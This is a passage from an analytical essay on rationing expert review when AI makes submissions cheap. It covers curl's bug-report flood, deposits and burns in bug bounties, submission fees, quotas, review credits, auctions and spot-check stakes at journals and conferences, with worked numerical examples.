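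The volume figures are clearer. Curl received twice as many reports without a reward as it had when it paid. Reporters still got public credit, and a confirmed vulnerability gets a CVE, a numbered entry in the international catalogue of known security flaws. If a report takes a dollar's worth of AI to produce, a little credit is enough reason to send one. Oyama and colleagues cite an older study by Kiran Sridhar and Ming Ng, covering more than 3,800 programme-months on HackerOne, which similarly found that the supply of reports responded only weakly to the size of the bounty. Sridhar and Ng concluded that hunters were mostly motivated by something other than money.

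### Too many true reports

By late May curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg as saying that his wife had voiced concern about his working hours for the first time in his life. In his weekly letter of June 5, Stenberg counted thirteen vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, a record for the project. The October 14 release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, including only the third that curl had rated high severity since 2021.

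Stenberg estimated in 2025 that checking a report takes between one and a half and twelve hours of expert work. At seven reports a week, that is about 10 to 84 hours. If curl had required a deposit that deterred every report describing neither a vulnerability nor a bug, about four reports a week would have remained, taking between 6 and 49 hours to check. The team would also still have had to fix the bugs and write a public advisory for each vulnerability, so even an ideal deposit would have left most of the work.

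A real deposit would have deterred some useful reports too. Suppose reporters value credit for a vulnerability at $200, and curl keeps a $100 deposit unless it confirms the vulnerability. If a report costs $1 to produce, sending it is worthwhile only if the chance of confirmation is at least 34%, about twice the actual rate. Many people who had found an ordinary bug would not have reported it. If curl also returned the deposit for ordinary bugs, a reporter with average chances would still expect to lose about $11 per report. The deposit would have to fall to about $72 for that reporter to break even.

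Some accurate reports have little value. Stenberg complains that AI models try endless combinations of curl's options until one does something unexpected, often in a sequence that no real application would use. Every CVE then requires security teams around the world to find and update their copies of curl. A deposit does not discourage these reports, because they are accurate and the sender gets the money back.

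The team also cannot simply dismiss such findings. Reporters can appeal to MITRE, the organisation that oversees the CVE catalogue, and someone else may assign a CVE number if curl will not. In February 2026 one reporter appealed over a flaw that appears only when a hostname starts with a dot, which the normal internet naming system does not allow. The curl team explained its refusal to MITRE three times before MITRE agreed in late June.

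### How curl rationed its time instead

The team first tried accepting no vulnerability reports during July 2026, and started accepting them again on August 3. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that one person emailed him a report during the break and he ignored it. The maintainers returned to working on new features and on documentation that had been neglected. Stenberg said the break was possibly the project's best decision in a long while, but he did not yet know whether attackers had gained from it.

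During the break, customers with a paid support contract still received full service. Anyone else who urgently needed the team's attention could have bought a contract, but nobody did. Stenberg took this to mean that commercial users were not worried. It may also mean that the people who find bugs are rarely the ones who would pay to have them fixed.

The closure delayed reports but did not reduce them for long. Since October 26, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities openly on GitHub, and has kept the private channel for serious ones. In recent years the team could quickly tell that more than 90% of submissions rated below "high". Stenberg hopes that more people will share the work, though he does not expect each report to take less of it. Attackers can read about a flaw before users have a fixed version, but the team accepts this for lesser flaws because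 it sees no way to avoid it.

This arrangement relies on reporters to sort their own findings, and a reporter who wrongly filed a critical flaw in public could do real damage. Stenberg considers the risk low because reporters almost never understate a problem. They often overstate one, but this only sends a minor report to the private channel, where the team redirects it.

The flood may also be temporary. Many of the bugs are old, and a commenter from the HAProxy project, replying to Stenberg's April post, thought AI tools were clearing a backlog that had built up over ten years or more. If so, reports should become rarer once projects have fixed the old bugs. Stenberg has mentioned a possible plateau within a few years, but tools are still improving and developers keep adding new bugs.

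### Bounties that charge for reports

Several cryptocurrency bounties take money from reporters. The approach suits them because their hunters usually have digital wallets and the rewards can be very large. The Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports the Ethereum blockchain, requires reporters to "burn", or permanently destroy, a small amount of ether, Ethereum's currency, before its form will accept a report. The form calculates the amount and sets a time limit for the payment. The foundation gives no refunds, even for valid reports.

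The burn is small compared with the rewards. The Ethereum Foundation's *bug bounty* page lists up to $2,000 for a low-severity bug and up to $1 million for a critical one. Suppose the burn were worth $20 and a report cost $1 to produce. To break even, a reporter hoping for $2,000 would need about a 1% chance of success, while one hoping for $1 million would need only 0.002%. Such a burn discourages bulk reports of minor bugs but does almost nothing to deter someone who sends many wild guesses about critical flaws.

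People also lose the burn if they report a real bug after someone else has, because the Foundation rewards only the first report. This matters more now that many people run similar AI tools on the same code. Someone who is 90% sure that a bug is real, but thinks there is an even chance that somebody has already reported it, has only a 45% chance of a reward.

The burn has not removed the queue. According to a notice on the form that collects it, a large increase in reports has delayed replies by several days. The Foundation does not include figures from before the burn in the notice, so it is hard to say how much longer the queue would be without it.

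Sherlock, which runs security reviews and bounties for blockchain projects, described a $250 deposit on every submission in an undated proposal to the payments project Superfluid. The deposit would filter out poor reports and pay Sherlock's auditors to check the rest. According to its current site, most programmes require a stake, and each sets its own amount. Under its *Platform Rules*, Sherlock gives no refund for a bug that was already public or had been found in an earlier audit.

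These rules require hunters to research what is already known before they submit, which saves reviewers from checking the same bug twice. But hunters cannot look up reports that others have sent privately, so Sherlock also requires a client that rejects a report as known or duplicate to produce evidence dated before the submission. This partly addresses Cohen's fear of sham bounties that keep deposits and refuse to pay, because a dishonest client cannot simply claim that it already knew about the bug.

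Sherlock's financial incentive to accept or reject a report depends on the size of the reward. It charges the client 10% of whatever the client pays the hunter, and it admits in its documentation that this could bias its judge towards finding bugs valid. Collecting forfeited deposits gives it an incentive to reject reports. With a $250 deposit, Sherlock would earn more from rejecting a report if the reward were below $2,500, and more from accepting it if the reward were above that. On a $1,000 bug, it would collect $100 if the report were valid and $250 if it were invalid. Sherlock's client Aave pays at least $100,000 for a critical flaw in its latest lending system, and the fee on a $100,000 reward would be $10,000.

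Either side can appeal the judge's decision to a committee of seven for $1,000, and then through an outside system for about $15,000. If the winner does not get the $1,000 back, a hunter owed $2,000 needs a better than even chance of winning for the first appeal to be worthwhile. Hunters therefore have the least reason to contest a rejection when the reward is small, which is also when Sherlock gains most from rejecting the report.

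Two other platforms charge less. Code4rena requires a $25 deposit in a digital currency tied to the dollar, according to its *Bounties* page. Hunters get it back if the report is valid or if the client accepts the problem but decides not to fix it, and lose it if the report is invalid. The platform closes any report that the client does not answer within 14 days. Its refund rules do not cover that case, so a hunter could reasonably worry about losing the deposit because a reviewer was busy.

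Cantina lets each programme decide whether to ask for a deposit, and gives $10 and $100 as examples. It refunds the deposit on most rejected reports and keeps it only for spam, low effort or AI-generated submissions. An earlier version of the rules, in Cantina's *deposits for bounty submissions*, also listed exaggerated severity. That penalty is useful because a reviewer who believes an inflated rating will put a minor bug ahead of a serious one. The penalty for AI-generated reports makes less sense now. Almost every report at curl uses AI, including the good ones, so a reviewer can learn little about whether a bug is real from how the report was written.

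Cantina's rules come closest to Cohen's proposal of a $100 deposit with generous refunds. Cohen suspected that many senders of AI-written reports had put real work into training models and filtering the results, and had some success, since otherwise they would not continue. A deposit suits these senders well because they can measure how often their reports succeed, and the deposit gives them a reason to filter more strictly until most of what they send is right.

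Sherlock's proposal to Superfluid included no before-and-after figures for its deposit. Such figures from early 2026 would be hard to interpret, because curl's confirmed rate at least tripled without a deposit. A platform that introduced one that winter would probably have seen better reports anyway. A convincing test would have to compare similar programmes with and without deposits over the same months.

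### Asking for proof instead of money

A project can instead require a proof of concept, a working demonstration that the bug exists. Oyama and colleagues report that GitHub tightened this requirement for its own bounty in May 2026. Code4rena requires a demonstration as well as the $25. The Ethereum Foundation discards any report without one and does not reply.

AI has made these demonstrations so easy to write that requiring one does not deter many people, but they still lower k, the cost of one review. If a working demonstration cut the cost of each review in the running example from $50 to $10, the project's $1,000 a week would cover all 100 contributions, and the project would not need to deter anybody. Stenberg adds that the curl team needs such a program anyway, to turn into a permanent test of the repaired code. A maintainer has to write one if the reporter does not.

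These savings depend on good demonstrations. A reader of Cohen's post warned that people who do not check their AI's report will not check its demonstration either. The reader had seen hundreds of reports in a security competition yield only a few valid issues. The demonstrations were often Python simulations, which were hard to follow and refute, and which could imitate failures that the real software would never have.

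The Ethereum Foundation's rules prevent much of this. For bugs in the software that runs the network, the demonstration has to work from start to finish, for example on a small private copy of the network set up with a tool called Kurtosis. Testing one function on its own does not count, because other parts of the system might stop the attack. The demonstration also has to start from conditions that could occur on the real network. This last rule would help with curl's strange combinations of options, because reporters would have to show that a failure could matter as well as that it can happen.

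The Foundation publishes these requirements as a checklist for AI agents. The agent first checks that the software is covered and the bug is serious enough, then checks that the demonstration is of the right type, and finally runs it. A submitter's agent can go through the same list before paying the burn, which can stop some bad reports before they reach a human. Sherlock also lets clients connect AI tools that spot duplicates and draft replies, though people still control the decision.

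Projects can also use AI to find bugs before outsiders do. By May 2026, AI scanners had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over eight to ten months. But the scans also produce more findings to review. In a later scan with a tool from Anthropic, curl's team confirmed five of 45 findings as vulnerabilities and judged 36 to be ordinary bugs. One of the remaining four was dangerously wrong because its suggested fix would have created the flaw it warned about, and noticing this took someone who knew the code well.

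In *Verifiable Bug Bounties in the Age of AI slop*, the security engineer Anto Joseph makes a more ambitious proposal, which is to use two cryptographic tools to make the demonstration mathematically checkable. A zkVM runs a program and produces a proof that it gave a certain result, which anyone can check much faster than rerunning the program. A zkTLS proof does something similar for data received from a website over an encrypted connection. A bounty program could then automatically reject every report without a valid proof. But a proof establishes only that a program reached a certain state. A reviewer would still have to decide whether that state is a vulnerability and how serious it is, which is a large part of the work at curl.

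### A model of what barriers do to a bounty

Deposits, proof-of-concept requirements and the limits that other platforms have introduced all make it harder for honest hunters to take part. Immunefi allows a new account one report every 24 hours until it has earned its first reward. Bugcrowd announced permanent bans in March 2026 for people who mass-submit poor reports, after its queue had grown by 334% in three weeks. Some programmes admit only hunters with a good record. Oyama and colleagues call all such burdens friction, and distinguish between deposits, the effort of writing a proof, limits on workload and identity requirements.

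Their model, from late 2026, combines these into one cost of taking part, c<sub>f</sub>, which only the expert hunters pay. (An attacker who also has a hunter's account would pay part of an identity requirement.) A company announces its bounty, hunters decide whether to join, and then hunters and attackers choose how hard to search for the same severe bugs.

A hunter's chance of finding a bug first is proportional to his or her own search effort, α, and falls as the others search harder. The expected reward can therefore be written as Aα, where A depends on the bounty, the boost to the hunter's reputation, the chance that a bug exists and the strength of the competition. The cost of effort rises with its square, so the hunter chooses α to maximise

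Aα − ½wα²,

where w is a constant that sets how costly effort is. The best choice is α = A/w. The expected reward is then wα², exactly twice the cost of the effort, which leaves the hunter ½wα² before friction. Each new hunter makes the competition stronger and lowers this payoff for everyone. Hunters therefore keep joining until

½wα² = c<sub>f</sub>.

This is the entry condition. In the main numerical example w is 2, so each hunter's effort α equals the square root of the friction c<sub>f</sub>. When friction rises from 0.1285 to 0.175, each remaining hunter's effort rises from 0.36 to 0.42. But the number of hunters falls from about 26 to 9, which cuts their total effort by 60%, from 9.25 to 3.68, so attackers win more of the races.

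The company's total cost is the damage from attacks plus the bounties it pays and the cost of review. Oyama and colleagues assume that review costs β for each unit of the hunters' total effort. The table gives the company's total cost, in the model's units, at several values of β.

| Review burden β | Cost with low friction | Cost with high friction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.10 | 14.28 | +1.18 |
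| 0.2 | 14.95 | 15.01 | +0.06 |
| 0.4 | 16.80 | 15.75 | −1.05 |
| 0.8 | 20.50 | 17.22 | −3.28 |

If review is free, the added friction costs the company 1.18, because the extra damage exceeds the saving on bounties. The fall in total effort saves 5.57 in review for each unit of β, so the friction breaks even when β is 1.18/5.57, or about 0.21, and helps the company above that. At the break-even point, review makes up about 13% of the company's total cost before friction rises. A company that spends a much smaller share of its total cost on review, with the rest going to attack losses and bounties, should be wary of new barriers.

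The threshold is higher for companies with more to lose. If a company loses 10 units from a successful attack instead of 30, friction starts to help it at a β of about 0.12. If it loses 100, friction helps only above 0.85. In that case, the higher friction drives out every hunter, which helps only because the company's review burden is so heavy that it would be better off with no bounty at all.

### How far the model applies to AI-written reports

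The thresholds depend heavily on how much attackers stand to gain, which companies cannot observe. In the main example, attackers win most races. When Oyama and colleagues reduced the gain so that attackers won between 5% and 50% of races, the threshold fell to between 0.03 and 0.20, so friction would help more companies.

The harm from friction also depends on whether attackers find the bugs that hunters would have reported. The paper cites RAND Corporation research that found two parties discovered the same vulnerability less than 1% of the time within 90 days, and about 40% of the time within fourteen years. Losing a hunter might therefore do little harm over a few months. But those figures predate current AI tools. Stenberg now sees very detailed duplicates of the same finding, and expects attackers to find many of the same flaws by running the same tools. If so, attackers are more likely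 than the older figures suggest to find a bug that went unreported because of a deposit.

Treating all kinds of friction as equivalent makes deposits look worse than they are. A deposit mainly burdens people who send bad reports, while requiring a proof of concept takes roughly the same effort from everyone. This difference doesn't show up in a model that leaves out worthless reports. A deposit should drive away fewer experts than the other barriers would if they reduced junk reports by the same amount.

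A company that introduces a barrier would see a shorter queue and a smaller bill within weeks, but might never be able to tell whether attackers were succeeding more often. In the main example, the drop in valid reports would become statistically detectable after about 13 reports. Detecting the rise in successful attacks would take about 112 attacks, more than most companies would ever record.

A company that can freely adjust its bounty does not need friction to reduce the number of hunters. If a platform imposes friction anyway, the company can win back only some of the lost hunters by raising its bounty. With β at 0.2, it raises the bounty from 17.3 to 19.7, keeps 42% of its hunters and still ends up with higher costs.

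The exception is a programme so easy to join that hunters take part even when the bounty is zero. The company then can't cut the bounty any further, and Oyama and colleagues find that friction can raise its profit if review is costly enough. In 2026, curl was close to this position. It had stopped paying bounties and reports had doubled, so it could reduce them only by adding some other kind of barrier or by no longer accepting reports.

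## Fees, quotas and auctions for a fixed number of reviews

A deposit deters people who expect their work to fail. It does little when most contributions are good but there are still too many for reviewers to read, as was nearly the case for curl by the summer of 2026. Academic journals have faced this problem for decades, and many charge for review.

### What economics journals charge

Submission fees are much more common at leading economics journals than at others. In *The Price of Submission*, the economist Johan Fourie found that 22.6% of 500 journals charged one in July 2026, including 68% of the top 50 and 2% of the bottom 50. The median fee was $143. Of the 66 journals that Fourie could match to a 2019 list, 23 had raised their fee, one had lowered it and two had abolished it.

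Fourie (2026), in *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation*, puts these fees at about 1% of a central estimate of what an acceptance is worth to its author. By the threshold formula for fees, a charge of that size deters only authors who think their chance of acceptance is below about 1%. The top five economics journals accepted about 6% of submissions in 2012, so even a typical author there would have found the fee worth paying, and something other than money must be limiting submissions.

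### Waiting as part of the price

Economists may send a paper to only one journal at a time, and a rejection can take months to arrive. *The Price of Submission* treats this delay as a price. Let V be the value of publishing in this journal, N the value of sending the paper straight to the next journal down, p the chance of acceptance, and δ the share of value that remains after the wait. Leaving out other costs of waiting, an author submits if

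δ[N + p(V − N)] − N ≥ F,

where F is the fee. The prize for acceptance is only V − N, because a rejected paper can still go to the next journal.

Suppose publication is worth $10,000 at this journal and $6,000 at the next one. Suppose also that authors' chances of acceptance are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and that the referees can handle 20 of 100 papers. The journal then needs a price that only authors with at least an 80% chance of acceptance will pay.

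| Value lost while waiting | Fee that leaves 20 submissions |
|---|---|
| None | $3,200 |
| 10% | $2,280 |
| 20% | $1,360 |
| 35% | $0 |

A slow journal can therefore have a low fee and still be badly short of referees. The delay is in effect a burn because, unlike a fee, it raises no money. If half of all submissions go to referees and each of these needs three reports, a $143 fee would provide about $95 per report. Only ten of the 500 journals report paying referees in any form, and Fourie's data can't show whether referees would write more reports for the money.

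A fee especially deters authors without research funds, while a delay especially deters those who need a publication before a tenure decision. In both cases, the authors who still submit are those who value the attempt most, not necessarily those with the best papers.

### Papers that go elsewhere

An author deterred by one journal's fee can usually submit the paper to another. Suppose a fee deters 30 authors from a journal that asks for three reports on each submission. Its referees write 90 fewer reports, but if all 30 authors submit to a similar journal that they would not otherwise have tried, the referees there have 90 more to write.

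Fourie's model measures this with the average number of journals an author tries. If there are five suitable journals and half of the unsuccessful authors continue after each attempt, a paper goes through 1.94 reviews on average. If everyone continues and no journal accepts the paper, it goes through five. A fee reduces the total work only if authors give up, try fewer journals, or move to journals that ask for fewer reports. Skipping a journal that would have rejected the paper saves some refereeing, as long as the author doesn't add another journal at the end. Nobody has yet tracked where deterred papers go, so it isn't clear that existing fees save the profession any refereeing.

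This problem is smaller for bug reports. A bug in curl can be fixed only in curl, so someone deterred from reporting it won't send the report to another project's reviewers instead, though they may use the same AI tool on another project.

### Quotas compared with fees

Many journals and conferences now limit how much each person can submit. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (Lawford, 2026) lists several recent examples. The preprint site arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, nearly twice as many as two years earlier, and in October it limited each submitter to two a month. *California Management Review* already had caps, found them insufficient and added a fee. Among AI conferences, AAAI allows each author ten papers for 2027. AISTATS allows twelve, but only three for authors who have never had a paper accepted at one of four major conferences.

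Lawford asks whether a quota or a fee gives reviewers better manuscripts when both lead to the same expected number of reviews. Authors pick their best manuscripts under a quota, whereas with a fee they submit every manuscript that seems worth the money.

Suppose Ana and Ben each have two manuscripts, and the reviewers can read two of the four. Ana's are worth $900 and $700, and Ben's are worth $600 and $300. Each manuscript is worth the same amount to its author as to science.

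| Rule | What the reviewers read | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| One submission each | Ana's $900 and Ben's $600 | $750 |
| $650 fee, Ana and Ben equally well off | Ana's $900 and $700 | $800 |
| $250 fee, money four times as tight for Ana | Ben's $600 and $300 | $450 |

If Ana and Ben are equally well off, the fee works better because it lets Ana submit both of her strong papers. If a dollar matters four times as much to Ana as to Ben, a $250 fee is as hard on her as a $1,000 fee would be on him, and she submits nothing.

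The table uses one set of manuscripts. If each manuscript's value is instead random, between $0 and $1,000, the reviewed work is worth $667 on average under the quota and $750 under a fee that is equally hard for both authors to pay. When money is four times as tight for one author as for the other, the average under the fee drops to $660. The quota does better once that ratio exceeds about 3.7.

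Lawford's general condition covers any number of authors, each with M manuscripts and a quota of K. The quota gives reviewed work of at least equal average value if

σ² + 2γ ≥ K(M − K) / [M²(M + 1)].

Here σ² is the variance, across authors, in the share of manuscripts they hold back because of the fee, and γ is the covariance between that share and the general quality of an author's work. The covariance is positive when the fee mostly deters better authors, which counts against the fee, and negative when it mostly deters weaker ones. In the example, the right-hand side is 1/12 (about 0.083). With the fourfold difference, Ben holds back 20% of his manuscripts on average and Ana 80%, so the left-hand side is 0.09 and the quota is slightly better.

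AI changes the comparison by giving each author more manuscripts. If Ana and Ben have ten each and still share two reviews, the quota is better than the fee once money is about 1.2 times as tight for one as for the other. The fee also has to rise to keep the number of reviews down, and it can eventually shut some authors out. If money is four times as tight for Ana as for Ben, she stops submitting once each of them has three manuscripts. In Lawford's example with many authors, half mind the fee 50% more than the rest, and the quota is two. Those who mind it more drop out once everyone has twelve manuscripts. Authors drop out completely only if there is a limit to how valuable a manuscript can be. Without one, a poor author would still pay for an occasional outstanding paper.

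Quotas also work better when authors are overconfident. Lawford cites a survey at a major computer science conference in which the median author gave their paper a 70% chance of acceptance, when about 25% of papers got in. Authors this optimistic will pay fees and post deposits for weak papers. Under a quota, they only need to know which of their papers is best. They seem fairly good at this, since authors' rankings of their own papers at another large conference, ICML, predicted later citations better than the reviewers' scores did.

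However, a quota on each author does not limit the total, which still grows as more authors arrive. An AI operator with many false identities gets a quota for each one. Co-authors can also take turns as the submitter, but counting a paper in full against every co-author's quota discourages collaboration. *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?* (Shah, 2026) proposes a quota designed for co-authored papers, and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* adopted a rule of this kind in July 2026.

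### How tight a quota has to be

The caps on papers per author at large AI conferences are too loose to save much review work. In *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026) report that ICLR, a machine-learning conference, will allow each author 20 papers in 2027, a number that fewer than 0.2% of its authors exceeded in the previous cycle. They simulated a much tighter limit of two papers per lead author, using a model fitted to two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers.

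The tighter limit saved 24% of reviewing hours, and the papers that authors dropped were worse on average than those they kept. But it excluded about 6% of the papers in the top 3%, because their authors had ranked them third or lower among their own papers. The simulation assumes that authors judge their own papers considerably more accurately than a single reviewer does. If they don't, the limit would exclude more of the best papers.

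ICLR also restricts papers by authors who have never published at a major venue, unless a co-author is qualified to review. In the simulation, this rule saved only about 4% of the hours. The newest authors made up 29% of all authors but led 76% of the papers it blocked. The blocked papers were about as good as the rest. A past acceptance was a poor guide to ability because the reviews that led to it were so noisy.

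### IJCAI's charge for a second paper

The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) introduced a fee in 2026 that works partly like a quota. Under IJCAI's *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025), a submission costs $100 if any of its authors appears on another submission. Somebody with a single paper usually pays nothing. Submitting a second paper costs $200, because the fee then applies to both, and each further paper adds $100. A student's only paper also incurs the fee if a supervisor who co-wrote it has another submission.

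IJCAI (2026) reported 6,342 full submissions and 858 acceptances. Its programme chair, Diego Calvanese, said the conference had maintained the quality of review partly because the policy limited submissions. The totals don't establish that the policy limited submissions, because they don't show how many papers would have arrived without the fee. A comparison with earlier years wouldn't establish it either, because IJCAI met jointly with the main European AI conference in 2026, and this probably brought in extra papers.

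IJCAI spends the money on its reviewers. According to its *PPI Reviewer Benefits*, those who did good work beyond their original assignment attend free, and others get 25% or 50% off registration. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that three reviewers spend two hours each on a paper. For six hours of review, $100 comes to about $17 an hour.

Zachariah (2025) objected in *The Price of Peer Review?* that the fee would solve a logistical problem by creating an inclusion problem. The exemption addresses much of this objection, since a researcher working alone on one paper pays nothing, but it doesn't help a poorly funded group whose members co-author several papers.

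### When ambitious work is cheap to imitate

*The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) gives another reason to charge for review. In its model, researchers know how good their work is, but the editor sees only a paper's scope, meaning how much it attempts, and uses that to decide how closely to review it. Strong researchers can stand out by attempting more, because weaker ones find this too hard to imitate.

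Suppose ten experiments used to be enough to distinguish a strong researcher. When AI makes experiments easier to run, weaker researchers can run ten as well, so the editor has to ask for twenty or thirty, and referees have to check them all. Achim shows that separating the two groups this way eventually takes more reviewing time than any fixed amount allows. The editor then has to treat some strong and weak papers alike, so referees spend more of their attention on weak work. Referees in the model volunteer more time when they expect it to establish more knowledge, so they begin to withdraw. Beyond some point, making research easier no longer increases the amount of verified knowledge and may reduce it, even if the editor makes the best possible decisions.

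In this model, cheaper research can reduce verified knowledge only because the editor loses information about quality, which they can't see directly. A fee can partly replace that information. If the fee rises with a paper's scope, it makes imitation costly again without giving referees more experiments to check. In Achim's example with two types of researcher, such a fee can produce the outcome that an editor who knew everyone's quality would choose, provided research is cheap enough. This depends on researchers knowing how good their work is. Better checking tools would also help, and the bottleneck may not appear if AI lowers the cost of review as quickly as the cost of research.

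### Paying with reviews

Another option is a review-credit scheme, in which authors earn credits by reviewing other people's papers and spend them to submit their own. If every paper needs three reviews and each review earns one credit, requiring three credits per submission brings in as much reviewing as submissions use up. Unlike a quota, this can increase the number of reviews.

*Reimagining Peer Review Process Through Multi-Agent Mechanism Design* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) proposes adjusting the price every month by a fraction of the gap between submissions and review capacity. If the fraction were 1%, a month with 100 submissions and capacity for 20 would raise the price by 0.8 credits. Newcomers would start with some credits, and unused credits would expire to prevent hoarding.

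*Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026) argues that credits are fairer than money. A low fee deters nobody and a high one excludes researchers without a rich institution, but people can earn credits through their own effort. Earning them is still harder for somebody with a heavy teaching load.

A more serious problem is that AI can write reviews as easily as papers. If a plausible review takes seconds to generate, credits take almost no effort to earn and no longer ration anything. Farooq and Iqbal propose scoring reviews for quality, partly with an AI model, and having people recheck a random 10% of the model's verdicts. The scheme therefore depends on telling honest reviews from careless ones, which is hard. They also want to verify researchers' identities, because every false account would otherwise come with starting credits. They planned a randomised trial at a software engineering workshop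 for 2026–27.

Arbuzov and colleagues suggest a simpler exchange, in which every submission names an author who must do some reading in return. These authors would first rank summaries, ten at a time, and only the highest-ranked papers would get full reviews. In the simulation, this takes 3.4 expert hours per submission instead of six and selects good papers more reliably. This result assumes that an author can judge a summary as accurately as a reviewer now judges a full paper, which nobody has tested.

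Such exchanges suit fields where submitters can review each other's work. They would be difficult to use at curl, because somebody who runs an AI scanner may not be able to assess another person's finding, and the team can't safely show strangers a serious flaw before fixing it.

### Auctions for review slots

To set a fee, a journal has to guess what price will bring in the right number of papers. An auction sets the price from authors' bids. Farooq and Iqbal contrast their credits with a 2021 proposal by Srinivasan and Morgenstern, which combines an auction for review slots with payments designed to encourage honest reviews. The proposal uses a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, in which the highest bids win and each winner pays the value of the bids they displace. If 100 people each bid for one of 20 slots, every winner pays the 21st-highest bid.

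The rule matters more when one person wants several slots. Suppose Ana and Ben are equally well off and bid what their manuscripts are worth. Ana wins both slots with bids of $900 and $700. She pays $900 because she has displaced Ben's bids of $600 and $300, and she gains $700. If each slot cost the highest losing bid, she would pay $1,200 and gain only $400. She could do better by withdrawing her $700 paper, since the highest losing bid would fall to $300 and she would gain $600 on the other. Under the VCG rule, withdrawing it would cut her gain from $700 to $600, so she has no reason to withhold a good paper.

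An auction fills exactly the available slots, and the proceeds can pay reviewers. But like a fee, it favours people with money. If a dollar matters four times as much to Ana, she bids only $225 and $175, and Ben wins both slots for a total of $400 with the weaker papers. Giving everyone equal bidding credits would remove that advantage, but overconfident authors would still bid too much. Auctions also need bids to arrive together, which suits a conference with a deadline better than a project that may receive an urgent security report at any time.

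### The good work that nobody reads

Whichever method a journal uses, it has to decide what to do with the papers its referees don't read. In *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation*, Fourie compares rejecting them unread with putting them through a less accurate automated check. Suppose 60 of 100 papers are good, and referees read 25 of the 100 at random without making mistakes. If the journal rejects the other 75, it accepts 15 papers, all good. But 45 of the 85 rejected papers are also good, so readers learn very little about a paper's quality from its rejection.

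In Fourie's example, the automated check passes three in four good papers and one in five bad ones. If the journal uses the check on the other 75 papers, it accepts about 49 good papers and six bad ones in total, and only a quarter of the rejected papers are good. Acceptance then makes a bigger difference to how readers should judge a paper than if the journal rejected those 75 unread, even though some accepted papers are bad. With these error rates, the check makes acceptance more valuable than rejecting unread papers does only if more than 41% of submissions are good.

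But authors can run the same check before they submit and fix only the flaws it detects. If that is easy enough, every paper that goes through the check passes. The journal would then accept all 60 good papers and 30 of the 40 bad ones.

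## Using stakes to choose what a human reads

Deposits, fees and quotas reduce the number of contributions. In the running example, they might cut 100 a week to 40, but the reviewers could still read only 20. If submitters choose how much to put at risk, or state how likely their work is to fail, the project can use this information to decide which 20 to read. It can also safely accept some work that nobody reads, because even a small chance of review deters bad work if the penalty is large enough.

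### A large stake as a warranty or as a bid

Suppose one submitter stakes $1,900 on a code change and another stakes $100 on a similar one. A reviewer with time to read only one change could reasonably choose either.

If the $1,900 is a warranty, the reviewer should read the other change, because its submitter has less to lose. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) describes a network that uses stakes this way. Strangers run AI models for one another, and each worker's recent earnings serve as collateral. The network audits a worker's jobs at a rate inversely proportional to that collateral, so doubling the collateral halves the audit rate. Cheaters can rejoin under a new name, but they start with no collateral, so the network audits them intensively.

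If the $1,900 is a bid for attention, the reviewer should read that change first. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, suggested a similar rule in *Prediction markets for content curation DAOs*, a proposal for filtering spam and scams from social media. People bet on whether a trusted moderator would approve a post, and the moderator reads only a few posts. In one version, the chance that the moderator reads a post is proportional to the amount bet on it, so a post with $1,900 bet on it is 19 times as likely to be read as one with $100.

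A project has to choose one of these rules and announce it, because submitters will set their stakes accordingly. The better choice depends mainly on what happens to unread contributions. If the project accepts them, it should treat stakes as warranties and read the work with the smallest stakes. If they wait in a queue, bad ones do no harm, and treating stakes as bids helps people with urgent and genuine work get it read.

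### The spot-check condition

Suppose a project accepts every contribution unless a spot check finds a fault, and reviews each one with probability r. Somebody sends a contribution that they know is bad. With probability 1 − r nobody reads it and the submitter gains G. With probability r a reviewer finds the fault and the submitter loses the stake S. The average gain is

(1 − r)G − rS,

which is zero or less if

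S ≥ G(1 − r)/r.

If G is $100 and the project reviews 5% of contributions, the stake S must be at least $100 × 0.95/0.05, or $1,900. Rearranging the condition gives r = G/(G + S) as the lowest review rate that deters bad work at a given stake.

| Stake | Lowest review rate that deters a $100 gain | Reviews per 100 contributions |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 50% | 50 |
| $400 | 20% | 20 |
| $1,900 | 5% | 5 |
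| $9,900 | 1% | 1 |

The project in the running example can review 20 of its 100 contributions, so a $400 stake from everyone would be enough. It could also let submitters choose how much to stake. If 67 of them post $1,900 and 33 post $100, the project needs to read about three contributions from the first group and 17 from the second, for a total of 20. People who can't afford $1,900 can still take part, though their contributions are more likely to be read. The required stake rises with volume, however. If 400 contributions arrive and the project can still read only 20, the review rate falls to 5% and everyone has to post $1,900.

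The condition applies only if a submitter who is caught gets no benefit from the bad work. If the project accepts work first and checks it later, the submitter may already have benefited. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025) points out this weakness of late audits. The stake then has to be at least G/r, or $2,000. Reviewers also miss faults. If they catch only 90% of the bad work they review, a 5% review rate catches 4.5% of all bad work, and the stake required under the original condition rises from $1,900 to about $2,122.

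Careless submitters are harder to deter than dishonest ones. With a stake of $1,900, a contribution that is certainly bad gains nothing on average. But if acceptance is worth $100 and the contribution costs $1 to produce, a submitter who thinks it has a 2% chance of being good still expects to profit. Deterring everyone whose work is more likely to be bad than good would take a stake of $3,860.

Honest submitters lose money when reviewers wrongly reject good work. If reviewers make this mistake in a fraction a of reviews, an honest submitter loses raS on average, which equals a(1 − r)G when the stake is just large enough to deter. The average loss is therefore about the same whether the project uses many checks with small stakes or few checks with large ones. With a 1% error rate and a 5% review rate, the average loss is 95 cents, but it comes from a 1-in-2,000 chance of losing $1,900. In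 one example in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, a 1% false-alarm rate makes the scheme unworkable, because any audit rate high enough to deter cheating would cost honest workers more than they would accept.

### Asking submitters how risky their work is

Random checks take as much time on safe contributions as on risky ones. To focus review on the risky ones, the project can ask each submitter to estimate the probability that their contribution would fail review. It then needs a charge that makes an honest estimate the cheapest.

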